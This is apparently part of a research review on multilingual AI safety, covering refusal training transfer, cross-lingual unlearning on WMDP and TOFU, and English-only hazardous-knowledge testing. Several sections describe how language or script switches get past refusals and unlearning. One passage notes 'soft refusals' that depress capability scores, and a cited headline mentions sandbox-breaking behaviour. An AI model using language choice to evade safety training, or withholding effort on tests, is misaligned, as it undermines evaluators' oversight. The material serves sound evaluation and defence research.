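If the harm signal is shared, refusal training in English should help in other languages too. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested this with RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. They took versions of Llama 3.1 that others had modified to refuse far less and trained them with DPO to prefer the refusals. The table gives the share of unsafe answers on 1,400 new requests per language. The low-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, although Aziz and colleagues count Polish as high-resource.

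| Training data | Examples | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 67.2% | 68.7% | 59.8% | 59.0% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.2% | 9.1% | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 0.6% | 5.2% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.2% | 2.9% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 6.0% |
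| Original Llama 3.1, for comparison | – | 1.6% | 4.4% | 2.0% | 18.5% |

Training on English examples alone removed most of the unsafe answers in every language. After this training, the 70-billion-parameter model still gave unsafe answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training in all 12 languages.

Krasnodębska and colleagues write that training in all the languages gave both models their lowest rates, but in their figures it gave the smaller 8B model the highest average of the four training sets, 3.5% against 2.5% for English only. The English-only version scored lower partly because it often answered in the wrong language. The share of its answers in the language of the question fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English counts as safe even though a Slovak speaker may not understand it.

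The full training set also has 12 times as many examples as the English one, so some of the 70B model's improvement could come from more training of any kind. The 8B results give a fairer comparison, because each version of that model was trained on one language with the same number of examples. The version trained in English gave unsafe answers 2.5% of the time across the 12 languages. The version trained in Latvian did so 20.8% of the time overall and 35% of the time in English. Even in Latvian, the English-trained version gave fewer unsafe answers (6.2%) than the Latvian-trained one (8.1%). Refusal training therefore transfers much better from English than to it, as Ivanova's signals did.

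Training in all 12 languages barely reduced general ability, with average accuracy on Global-MMLU falling by 0.2 points in the 70B model and 0.3 in the 8B model. The 8B model's writing declined more, especially in low-resource languages, where it became less fluent and followed instructions less well. The main results do not test for over-refusal, a serious omission because the preferred answer in the training data is always a refusal. The two classifiers that filtered the training data also graded the answers, with GPT-4o-mini settling disagreements, so any mistakes both classifiers make would not show up in the results.

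### Training the shared safety pathways

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked whether training only the parts of the model involved in refusal would work as well. They identified neurons that contribute to refusals but not to ordinary answers, traced the links between them from layer to layer, and called these chains safety pathways. Some pathways appeared in both English and another language, and before this training, models were safer in languages that shared more pathways with English. They then trained the models on harmful requests and refusals in English and in translation, changing only the English pathways, which make up less than 1% of the parameters.

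Across English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili, the rate of unsafe answers to MultiJail questions fell from 12.3% to 2.3% in Gemma-2-9B and from 34.9% to 4.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's rate in Swahili fell from 37.8% to 5.7%. When the researchers left a language out of Gemma's training data, Gemma's rate in that language still fell, from 10.1% to 3.9% on average over five such languages.

Most of the improvement in Llama came from the training data rather than the choice of pathways. In a test of 12 languages, training a random set of pathways of the same size cut unsafe answers from 31.9% to 9.0%, compared with 5.0% for the safety pathways. The choice mattered more in Gemma, where the random set cut the rate only from 10.9% to 9.6% and the safety pathways cut it to 2.5%. But LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to the weights, did as well there as training the safety pathways.

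Miao and colleagues also trained Gemma's pathways on English data alone, which reduced unsafe answers to MultiJail questions to 3.9%. The English data therefore provided more than four-fifths of the improvement, and the translated examples added the rest.

The side effects were small but varied by model. Llama's accuracy fell from 51.9% to 51.4% on multilingual exam questions and barely changed on maths problems. Refusals of XSTest's harmless questions fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3-8B.

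### Template-based data for 60 languages

Translated requests may miss harms specific to a place, such as support for a local extremist group. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) included some of these harms in MSafeTemp, a dataset they created for *How I Aligned Your Model*. They turned English requests into templates, translated the templates, and used them to generate harmful requests, similar but harmless ones, and some with local references. The test set covers 60 languages and the training set 44.

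The size and direction of the gap depended on the model. Olmo-3.1-32B gave no unsafe answers to the 200 English test requests but answered 13.7% of the translations unsafely. Llama-3.3-70B answered 13.0% of the English requests unsafely, compared with 5.3% of the translations. Yoon and colleagues had found Llama-3.3-70B less safe in Vietnamese and Arabic than in English, so the choice of requests can reverse the result. Local references raised the rate of unsafe answers for some models but lowered it for most.

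Neuwinger and colleagues then trained several models on refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests and general instruction data, followed by DPO. These are the results for models that already had instruction training, before and after:

| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals of matched harmless requests | Refusals on OR-Bench | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
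| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 82.6% → 34.6% | 61.6% → 61.7% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 83.2% → 38.4% | 70.2% → 64.0% | 80.2% → 72.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 52.5% → 49.8% | 67.1% → 62.3% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 4.6% → 24.8% | 72.0% → 63.6% | 84.0% → 68.5% |

All four models gave fewer unsafe answers, and the drop was almost as large in languages missing from the training data. But performance on other tasks fell more than with the other two methods. All four models lost between 7 and 16 points in maths, and three lost between 5 and 8 points on MMLU. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the quality of the general instruction data contributed to the loss in maths. If so, better data might prevent some of it.

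Over-refusal fell in the Apertus models, which had refused many harmless requests before training, but Olmo's refusal rate on the matched harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. Some of these refusals may be reasonable. Human reviewers agreed that the requests were harmless in only 65% of cases, and the judge model that Neuwinger and colleagues used classified about 20% of the OR-Bench questions as harmful.

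## Whether knowledge removed in English is still there in other languages

Refusal training changes whether a model states what it knows. Unlearning is meant to go further and make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, such as private records, copyrighted text or material about weapons. Retraining without the data would achieve this but is too expensive for a large model. Developers instead adjust the existing weights, usually by training the model away from the unwanted answers while preserving its behaviour on other text. This doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is gone, so they have to test whether it remains, usually in one language.

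### A check in English

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built a test of dangerous knowledge with 4,157 four-option questions in English on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, but leave out the most dangerous material because publishing it would be risky. Writing them cost more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. A developer who wanted the same test in 20 languages would also need specialists to check the translations, so a single English set is the practical choice.

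Li and colleagues also developed an unlearning method, CUT. It pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards those expected of a novice, while keeping activations on ordinary text close to their original values. In Zephyr-7B, an open model, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biosecurity questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity ones, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Linear probes trained on the model's activations recovered the answers only slightly better than chance.

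These are good results for English, but a model would also score about 25% if it still had the facts and had only lost the ability to recall them when asked in English.

### Teaching and removing invented facts

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, tested knowledge removal across 174 combinations of language and script. They worked mainly with TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors, so no model could know the answers beforehand. They started with three small open models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B) and fine-tuned a separate copy of each on TOFU in each of 27 languages, producing 81 models.

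For each taught model, they trained a second one on the same data without the 10% of questions chosen for removal, to see how a model behaves if it never learned those facts. They then removed those facts from each taught model with three methods, working in the language it was taught in.

Finally, they measured answer likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the reference answer, adjusted for the answer's length. They varied the language of the question and the language of the answer separately. For example, a model taught in English might get a question in Thai and an answer in English, or both in Thai. GPT-5.2 produced the translations.

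Their main score is residual access, the share of the access gained from teaching that remains after removal:

R = (unlearned − never taught) / (taught − never taught)

Suppose a model that learned a fact in English assigns a likelihood of 0.30 to the correct Swahili answer, and 0.20 after unlearning. A model that never learned the fact assigns 0.10. The share of access that remains is R = (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.5, so removal, 1 − R, is 50%. If the likelihood after unlearning were 0.05, R would be −0.25 and removal 125%, because the answer would be less likely than under the model that never learned the fact.

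### How far the taught facts spread

The table shows how much teaching raised answer likelihood over the original model. The last column gives the share of other languages in which the facts became accessible, which the researchers define as a likelihood of at least 0.10 and a gain of at least 0.05 when the question and answer are both in that language.

| Model | Question and answer in the teaching language | Only the question in another language | Both in another language | Languages with access |
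|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya | +0.85 | +0.49 | +0.14 | 65.3% |
| Qwen3 | +0.84 | +0.47 | +0.10 | 65.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | +0.76 | +0.45 | +0.03 | 29.6% |
| Average | +0.82 | +0.47 | +0.09 | 53.5% |

More than half of the gain remained when only the question changed language, but only about a ninth remained when the answer changed too. This fits the evidence that models process questions in largely the same way across languages, then produce answers in a language-specific way. Teaching in Spanish, not English, gave the largest average gains across the other languages in all three models.

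The figure of 0.09 probably understates what the models could express in other languages. Answer likelihood measures the probability of one exact wording. A model trained on the original sentences can reproduce them word for word, but it may have learned the fact and, in Thai, give a higher probability to a different phrasing from the translator's. The gains are measured against the model before any teaching, so some of them may also reflect the style of the answers rather than the facts.

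### How much removal carries over

SimNPO treats the answers to be forgotten as rejected answers, much as DPO does. GradDiff trains the model to make those answers less likely and the other answers more likely. RMU, which Skow and colleagues credit to the WMDP paper, changes the model's activations. The table shows average removal, where 100% means that the result matches the model that never learned the facts.

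| | SimNPO | GradDiff | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer in the source language | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Only the question in another language | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Both in another language | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removal | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

The first row is close to 100% by design, because Skow and colleagues stopped each method at the first checkpoint where it had removed at least 95% of the access in the source language, to compare the other languages fairly. At that point, RMU had removed only 64% of the access in the other languages, and in the worst language three-quarters remained. A test in the source language alone would have shown at most 5% remaining.

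GradDiff looks best, but its 110.5% means it pushed the answers below the level of a model that never learned them. This could reflect general damage in the other languages rather than precise removal. Even so, about a quarter of the access to the knowledge remained in the worst language.

Facts sometimes survived in high-resource languages too. After RMU, they were most accessible in Russian for 27 of 70 models and in English for 10. A developer who removed a fact in another language could therefore find it still accessible in English.

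Removing a fact in one script can leave it largely intact in another script of the same language. In one example, researchers used Hindi questions in Latin letters to remove a fact about a fictional author. The likelihood of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 for the romanised question, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same question in the usual Hindi script.

### Facts learned in several languages

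A model trained on a fact in both English and Swahili may still retain it after removal in English. Skow and colleagues taught each of nine models the same facts in six languages, then used SimNPO to remove them in one or more of those languages.

English was the best single language for removal in eight of the nine models, but removal in English still left 64–77% of the access to the facts in the other five languages. When the models had learned the facts in only one language, removal with SimNPO left an average of about 18% in the other languages. The experiments differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that removal spreads much less to languages in which the model learned the facts directly.

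The researchers also had the models write answers, and another language model judged whether the answers disclosed the facts. The table gives averages for the nine models.

| Languages used for removal | Answers that fully disclosed the fact | Unreadable answers | Loss of likelihood on other taught facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best three of the six | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
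| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

The 55.3% appears to include answers in English, where the model should disclose little, so the rate in the other five languages could be as high as 66%. Removing the facts in all six languages worked much better than removing them only in English, but produced more than five times as many unreadable answers. Skow and colleagues also warn that it does more damage to facts the model should keep, though in these averages the damage was almost the same.

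COVER compares how the model represents translations of harmless text to choose three languages in which to remove knowledge. On new sets of TOFU facts, it left 8–27% less access to the removed facts in the remaining languages than an average choice of three languages did. The improvement was only 3–6% on real news documents with human translations, with prompts from the start of a document.

### Other studies of cross-lingual removal

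Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, studied what knowledge survives when it is removed in many languages at once. They taught Llama-3.1-8B facts about 200 invented people in eight languages, then removed 1%, 3% or 5% of those facts in the same eight. They left Spanish and Afrikaans out of both steps. Their Knowledge Persistence Score is the share of facts that the model still answers correctly in other languages, among those it no longer answers correctly in one.

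With one common method, NPO, the average score across the eight languages was 15% after removing 1% of the facts, 37% after removing 3% and 31% after removing 5%. For Spanish and Afrikaans, it was 10%, 12% and 15%. The score isn't corrected for guessing, and a model could guess some attributes, such as a person's nationality. Facts that had disappeared in English were the least likely to survive elsewhere, with 7–17% surviving in the other training languages and 5% in the two held-out ones. Of the facts that had disappeared in Bengali, up to 41% survived in the other training languages, so a test in Bengali would have missed more. But these figures are only for removal in eight languages, and Skow and colleagues found much more left after removal in English alone.

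Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, translated TOFU into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, with romanised versions of the last two. They used TOFU's statistical test of whether the unlearned model's outputs differ from those of a model that never learned the facts, with a p-value above 0.1 counting as successful forgetting. Six of the seven methods failed in Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya-23 even when removal and testing were both in English, so their failure in Spanish is little evidence of a difference between languages. Only the researchers' own method, UNLEARN, passed. It identifies the part of the weights associated with the facts and subtracts it.

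These are the p-values for UNLEARN after removal in English and in Hindi:

| Tested in | Llama 3, removed in English | Aya-23, removed in English | Llama 3, removed in Hindi | Aya-23, removed in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.315 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 0.248 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Italian | 0.249 | 0.263 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Hindi | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.154 | 0.194 |
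| Romanised Hindi | 0.174 | 0.149 | 0.090 | 0.156 |

Knowledge removed in English also tested as removed in Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi, but not in Hindi script. Removal in Hindi did not carry over to English, Spanish or Italian.

The test detects any difference from the reference model, so a model can fail it without still knowing the facts. Gradient ascent, one of the simpler methods, reduced Llama 3's score for general ability to zero, and the model still failed by a very large margin. Llama 3's general score in Hindi also fell after removal in English, from 0.41 to 0.28, so damage to its Hindi could explain some of its failure in that language. Residual access is more informative because its sign shows whether a model is above or below the level of one that was never taught the facts.

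Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, use the same experiments to argue that passing a test in one language should not count as evidence of privacy. They propose testing first with the original questions, then with translations and paraphrases, and finally with deliberate attempts to recover the information. They report that bilingual reviewers approved 93–99% of a sample of the translations, so translation errors are unlikely to explain the differences. Because the paper relies on the same experiments, it adds no independent evidence that facts survive.

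The studies broadly agree that removing facts in one language can leave them accessible in others, and that this is more likely when the script differs. Removal carries over better from English to other languages than the other way round, as does refusal training. Lizzo and Heck found that removing facts in several languages at once improved forgetting in every language they held out, and Skow and colleagues likewise got better results with three and six languages. However, both groups used TOFU, and Hwang and colleagues modelled their data on it, so the studies agree only about one narrow kind of fact.

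### From invented facts to hazardous knowledge

These experiments used mostly invented facts that the models had just learned in fine-tuning. Models learn the subjects in WMDP during pretraining, when they may have been trained on the same information in thousands of documents over a much longer period. Lizzo and Heck acknowledge that models may represent knowledge from pretraining differently.

An earlier study, *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Choi, Min and Choo, 2024), comes closer to testing pretraining knowledge, because it did not teach the models anything first. It found that unlearning with English data alone barely affected how well BLOOM predicted the same text in other languages. But it measured the share of next tokens that BLOOM predicted correctly in ordinary sentences. BLOOM predicted these sentences no better than others from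 the same collection, so it probably had no specific memory of them to remove. The study also made models unlearn real facts from the BMLAMA dataset, but in nine languages at once rather than in English alone.

None of these six papers uses English text to remove a hazardous subject from a model and then tests that model on WMDP's questions in other languages. Researchers could run that experiment, but they could not easily calculate residual access, which requires a model that never learned the subject. For knowledge learned in pretraining, they would have to train a new model from scratch. Without one, they would have to compare scores with the 25% expected from guessing.

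Suppose a model answers 55% of the biosecurity questions correctly in French, and RMU then lowers its English score to 25%. If 36.5% of the access remained in French, the average for other languages after RMU in the 174-language study, the French score would be about 36%. If the model had also learned the subject from French text and 70% of the access remained, as in the six-language experiment, the French score would be 46%.

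The true figure could be lower or higher. A model that learned virology almost entirely from English papers might depend on the same stored knowledge in every language, so removing it in English could remove it in all of them. A model also trained on Chinese or Russian virology texts might keep much more of that knowledge.

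## What a knowledge test run only in English can and cannot show

Li and colleagues wrote WMDP in English, as are most tests of hazardous knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reports in its issue brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that public benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities and for CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks are especially concentrated in English. Developers use such tests to help decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, so whatever an English test misses could affect those decisions.

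### An English score as a lower bound

Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions when asked in English. It may know some of the other 400 as well, and state them when someone asks in Russian, rewords the question or allows longer reasoning. Each of these facts would raise the total. None could lower it, because failing in Russian does not cancel a success in English. The English score is therefore a lower bound on the share of the tested facts that the model knows:

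share known = s + (1 − s) × h

If a model states a share s of the facts in English, and would state a share h of the missed facts if asked another way, it knows s + (1 − s)h of the facts. With h at 10%, a model with s = 60% knows 64% of the facts, and a model with s = 90% knows 91%. The English score is a lower bound on what the model knows, and the bound gets tighter as the score rises because fewer facts remain to be found.

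An observed score has to be corrected for guessing before it can be used as s. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b answered 86.3% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. With four options per question, that corresponds to knowing about 82% of the answers, so testing in another language could reveal at most 18 points of extra knowledge on these questions. Answers memorised from a leaked copy of the test also inflate the score, and no formula can correct for them.

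The bound covers only the questions in the test. A test written from English sources will include few facts recorded only in Russian sources, and translating it into Russian would not add more of them. An English-only test can therefore miss knowledge because its questions are in the wrong language or because none of them is about the fact.

A test run only in English gives a lower bound on what a model knows, so it can show that the model has reached a danger threshold but not that it has stayed below one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, a threshold it calls CB-1. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, which requires replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. If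 the tests behind these judgements were in English, testing in other languages could in principle overturn the second judgement but not the first.

### Local facts, textbook science and hazardous knowledge

An English-only test underestimates a model's knowledge most for facts that people write about mainly in another language. The four frontier models in INCLUDE-2.0 answered about one in eight region-specific questions correctly only in the original language, although lucky guesses and poor translations account for some of these. The effect depends on the language of the documents, not the country, which is why asking in Nigerian languages added few or no correct answers in Afolabi and colleagues' test of Nigerian statistics.

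Asking a model textbook science questions in Russian should add little to its English score. Every language with a large web presence has pages about photosynthesis, but English has the most. Zhang and colleagues found English ahead on culture-agnostic questions for every model and language in their main results. Frontier models did slightly better in the original language than in English on INCLUDE-2.0's region-agnostic questions, but this may reflect faulty translation into English. Asking again in English with more reasoning could add much more than asking in Russian, as it did in Calderon and colleagues' tests.

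Most of the biology and chemistry behind hazardous technical knowledge is textbook science, but some practical details may appear mainly in journals, patents or theses in other languages. Those details would behave more like local facts. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 hazardous questions concern facts with good English documentation and 100 concern facts recorded mainly elsewhere. If testing in another language adds correct answers on 1% of the first group and 12% of the second, the total gain is 9 + 12 = 21 answers. The overall score rises by only 2.1 points, while the score on the 100 questions rises by 12 points. An evaluator who reported only the overall score would probably dismiss the difference.

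Small differences can still matter for a task with many steps. If a model gets each of ten independent steps right 90% of the time, it completes the task 35% of the time. At 92% per step, it completes the task 43% of the time. Real steps are not independent, and a person using the model can look up some of what it misses, so this calculation exaggerates the effect for many tasks.

The mixture above is hypothetical because the studies of cross-lingual recall covered earlier asked about geography, culture, exam subjects and public figures, not hazardous material. The size of h also depends on the model and on how hard the evaluator has already tried to elicit the knowledge in English. A weak model may seem to have more hidden knowledge in other languages than it does, because many of its correct answers are guesses.

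### The Frontier Model Forum's brief

In its brief of 7 July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum applies this reasoning to dangerous capabilities. It argues that technical knowledge is spread across non-English literature and communities, so English-only assessments "may understate what a model can surface" when the relevant knowledge is mainly available in other languages.

The Forum gives no measurement or citation for that claim. The evidence it cites concerns safeguards: two papers on why safety training weakens across languages, the joint exercise that Singapore led, and an earlier Singapore challenge in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries elicited over 1,000 stereotypes from models in regional languages. These results show that changing the language changes what models refuse and which biases they express. But a model could behave this way without knowing any hazardous fact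 that it fails to state in English. The best support for the claim comes from tests such as INCLUDE-2.0, though these cover local facts, which may not resemble technical ones.

"Surface" also covers more than parametric knowledge. A model with a search tool could find a Russian paper it never learned. In Meta's tests, models did much better on questions about specific scientific papers when they could search a collection that contained those papers. A closed-book test cannot show whether such a model searches in other languages, so an evaluator would need to check that separately.

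The practices that the Forum proposes are more detailed than its evidence. Since nobody can test thousands of languages in depth, it suggests tiers:

| Tier | Languages | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, presence of risk actors, variety of scripts and language families, and available resources | Full capability tests |
| Middle | Additional languages | Basic capability tests |
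| Lowest | Low-resource languages | A minimum safety standard and targeted research |

Tests of safeguards should cover more languages than this, because someone trying to evade the safeguards can choose any language. The tiers suit these tests better than they suit the search for hidden knowledge. For that search, a developer would want to rank languages by how much relevant technical literature exists in each, which the Forum's criteria cover only loosely.

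The Forum also recommends that native speakers write test questions from scratch. Translated questions can shift in meaning and miss harms that have no English equivalent. If the English original has leaked into training data, the translation may be compromised too. Questions written from local sources also cover facts that an English test set leaves out. But an evaluator cannot compare a Russian score on Russian-written questions with an English score on different questions, so each new question still needs a careful English translation. Romanou and colleagues used this design for INCLUDE-2.0 and had a model translate the questions.

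The Forum says that automatic graders need separate validation in each language and cultural context, and that developers should report results by language, script, type of harm, elicitation method and disagreement between raters. In the joint exercise, a grader missed about half of the unacceptable answers in Japanese, which shows why validation in English alone is not enough. For hazardous knowledge, the people who check a grader must know both the language and the science.

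The last proposal is to measure a separate uplift baseline for each language. Uplift is how much better people do with a model's help than without it. Suppose people who search the web in English complete 40% of a laboratory exercise on their own and 50% with the model. People who search in another language, with fewer good sources, might complete 20% on their own and 45% with the model. The model's answers are worse in the second language, but its uplift there is 25 points, compared with 10 in English. A baseline measured only in English would miss this difference.

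A 2024 essay in TIME noted that studies of whether language models help people obtain information about biological weapons had almost never tested languages other than English. Its concern was that people with little English no longer need to translate their questions and the results, not that a model's answers might be more dangerous in Arabic or Russian than in English. This easier access is a good reason to run such studies in other languages even if English-only knowledge tests miss nothing.

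Testing in other languages is expensive because each one requires people who are both fluent in it and expert in a sensitive field. The Forum notes that export-control law can restrict who may see the questions, and that the questions could leak through any translator, translation service or annotation platform.

### The case for testing mainly in English

English is probably the best single language for testing technical knowledge. Most international scientific journals publish in English, and English makes up the largest share of the web text that models train on. A developer with a fixed budget might learn more from 500 new expert questions in English than from translating 500 existing ones into Russian. Like an English-only test, a Russian-only test would give a lower bound on what a model knows, and for most technical facts that bound would probably be looser.

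Testing more thoroughly in English may recover much of the knowledge that testing in another language would. In Diskind and colleagues' experiments, at least two-thirds of the apparent gain from trying many languages also appeared when the model made the same number of attempts in the language of the question. Developers already do some of this. Meta, for example, tried several system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation), reported the best result for each area, and gave models ten attempts at each cybersecurity challenge. Models that reason before answering can also reason in other languages without being told to.

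However, these gains from repeated attempts come from counting a question as known if any answer is right, which also counts lucky guesses. When Diskind and colleagues asked English questions about facts from a single language's Wikipedia, letting the model choose its reasoning language still gained 7 points over reasoning in English. Retrying in English seems to substitute well for using other languages on widely documented facts, but less well on facts with few English sources.

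Missing facts may also not be what limits the strongest models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of a biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Teams of experts worked with the model on research problems, and 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no team's plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating the novelty of small variations on existing work. Recalling a few more facts in Russian would not make a model with that weakness a substitute for an expert.

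This argument is persuasive for the threshold Anthropic was assessing, which concerns new weapons and expert judgement. It is weaker where the main obstacle is a missing practical detail, because one fact available only through another language could make a difference that would not show up in a test of judgement.

### A paired test of 1,000 questions

A developer can estimate how loose the bound is by asking the same questions in English and in another language. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions once in English and once in Russian, with these results:

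| | Right in Russian | Wrong in Russian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 600 | 80 | 680 |
| Wrong in English | 50 | 270 | 320 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

English leads by 68% to 65%. Because both scores come from the same questions, only the 130 questions with different outcomes affect the uncertainty. With E questions right only in English, R right only in Russian and n questions in total:

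standard error = √(E + R − (E − R)² / n) / n = √(130 − 0.9) / 1,000 = 0.0114

The difference is 3 points with a standard error of 1.1, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.8 to 5.2 points. With the same scores on two different sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error would be 2.1 points, and the lead could easily be chance. Smaller tests have the same problem even with pairing. The same proportions on WMDP's 408 chemistry questions would give a standard error of 1.8 points.

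The 3-point lead for English is a poor measure of what the model knows but did not show in English. The 50 questions it answered correctly only in Russian are better evidence, and they would matter just as much if English led by 20 points. Adding them to the English score would raise it from 68% to 73%. But the model had only one attempt at each question, so it might have been able to answer some of them in English.

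Models often answer the same question differently on different attempts. Suppose a model gets each of 200 questions right half the time in either language. If each question is asked once in each language, on average 50 will be right in both languages, 50 only in English, 50 only in Russian and 50 in neither. If the model also knows 30 facts that it can state only in English, the average result is 80 questions right only in English and 50 right only in Russian. Yet the model knows nothing that it can state only in Russian, because it has an even chance of answering each of those 50 questions correctly on the next English attempt.

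The evaluator therefore needs to ask the 50 questions again in both English and Russian, since some of the original Russian answers may have been lucky. A reasonable procedure is to discard the first answers, ask each question eight more times in each language, and count a fact as known in Russian but missed in English only if the model is right at least six times in Russian and at most twice in English. A question that the model gets right half the time in both languages meets both conditions 2.1% of the time, so if all 50 were like this, about one would pass by chance. If the model guesses at random among four options, a question passes 0.3% of the time. If ten questions passed, most of them would probably reflect a real difference between the languages.

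The rule is so strict that it would miss about 45% of the facts that the model states in Russian seven times out of ten and never in English. It also works only if guesses vary. A model that always picks the same option because of a name or another cue in the Russian text would pass without knowing the answer, so the evaluator would want to repeat the remaining questions without answer options.

When a model fails a question in English, the evaluator should also do more than repeat the same prompt. The evaluator can allow longer reasoning, add the original spelling of a name, or mention which country's literature covers the topic. If the model then answers correctly in English, the first English test was weak, and the developer can improve it without translating anything. English testing misses the facts that the model still gives only in Russian, at least with the methods tried.

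### Refusals counted as wrong answers

Refusals, which are most likely on hazardous subjects, can distort both the English score and the comparison between languages. Suppose the same 1,000 questions resemble requests that a model learned to refuse, and that the model refuses less often in Swahili than in English:

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 150 | 20 |
| Answered correctly | 680 | 706 |
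| Answered incorrectly | 170 | 274 |
| Score with refusals counted as wrong | 68.0% | 70.6% |
| Score on answered questions | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| Possible range if the model had answered everything | 68.0–83.0% | 70.6–72.6% |

The model is more accurate in English than in Swahili on the questions it answers, but it also refuses more often in English. If refusals are counted as wrong, it therefore scores higher in Swahili, and an evaluator might mistake this refusal gap for hidden knowledge that Swahili reveals. This mistake is especially likely in the languages where safety training carries over least well.

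Leaving out refused questions can still bias a score, because the model may refuse the questions it knows most about, or only the difficult ones. Reporting refusals separately shows how much they could matter. Meta did this for WMDP, where gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry ones, and the other three models refused none. If the roughly seven chemistry refusals were counted as wrong, answering those questions could have raised the model's score from 73.3% to at most 75.0%, well within the margin of error of 4.3 points. Refusals were more common, at 3–4%, on Meta's own tests of practical biological knowledge.

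Meta also describes "soft refusals", in which gpt-oss-120b gave general advice about a cybersecurity challenge instead of carrying out the steps. It suspects this contributed to the model's score of zero on the hardest challenges. A grader that looks for an explicit refusal would mistake such an answer for a lack of ability. Multiple-choice questions largely avoid the problem, because a general answer does not select an option.

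Refusals may distort comparisons less across well-resourced languages. Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024), in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, gave five leading models of the time 100 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages. They found no evidence that the models refused these prompts more often in languages with less text. However, an average over languages can hide a large difference in one of them, as shown by the extra refusals that Yoon and colleagues later found in Gemma-3-27B's Ukrainian answers.

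The most direct remedy is to test a version of the model that never learned to refuse. Developers often keep such a "helpful-only" version from the training process. The different versions of one model can give quite different scores:

| Version | Trained to refuse | Filters that block requests | What a wrong or missing answer could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product for the public, such as Claude Fable | Yes | Strict | Ignorance, a refusal or a block |
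| Restricted product, such as Claude Mythos | Yes | Looser | Ignorance, a refusal or, less often, a block |
| Helpful-only | No, or much less | None in the test | Ignorance or poor elicitation |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so any difference between their scores comes from the safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's filters block most biology research tasks, and Anthropic then supplies an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 5. A biology test run on the public product would therefore partly measure Opus 5. The test's results could also change even if the model's knowledge stayed the same, because Anthropic reduced biology blocks by about 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The Forum's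 advice to test the model and the deployed product separately addresses this problem.

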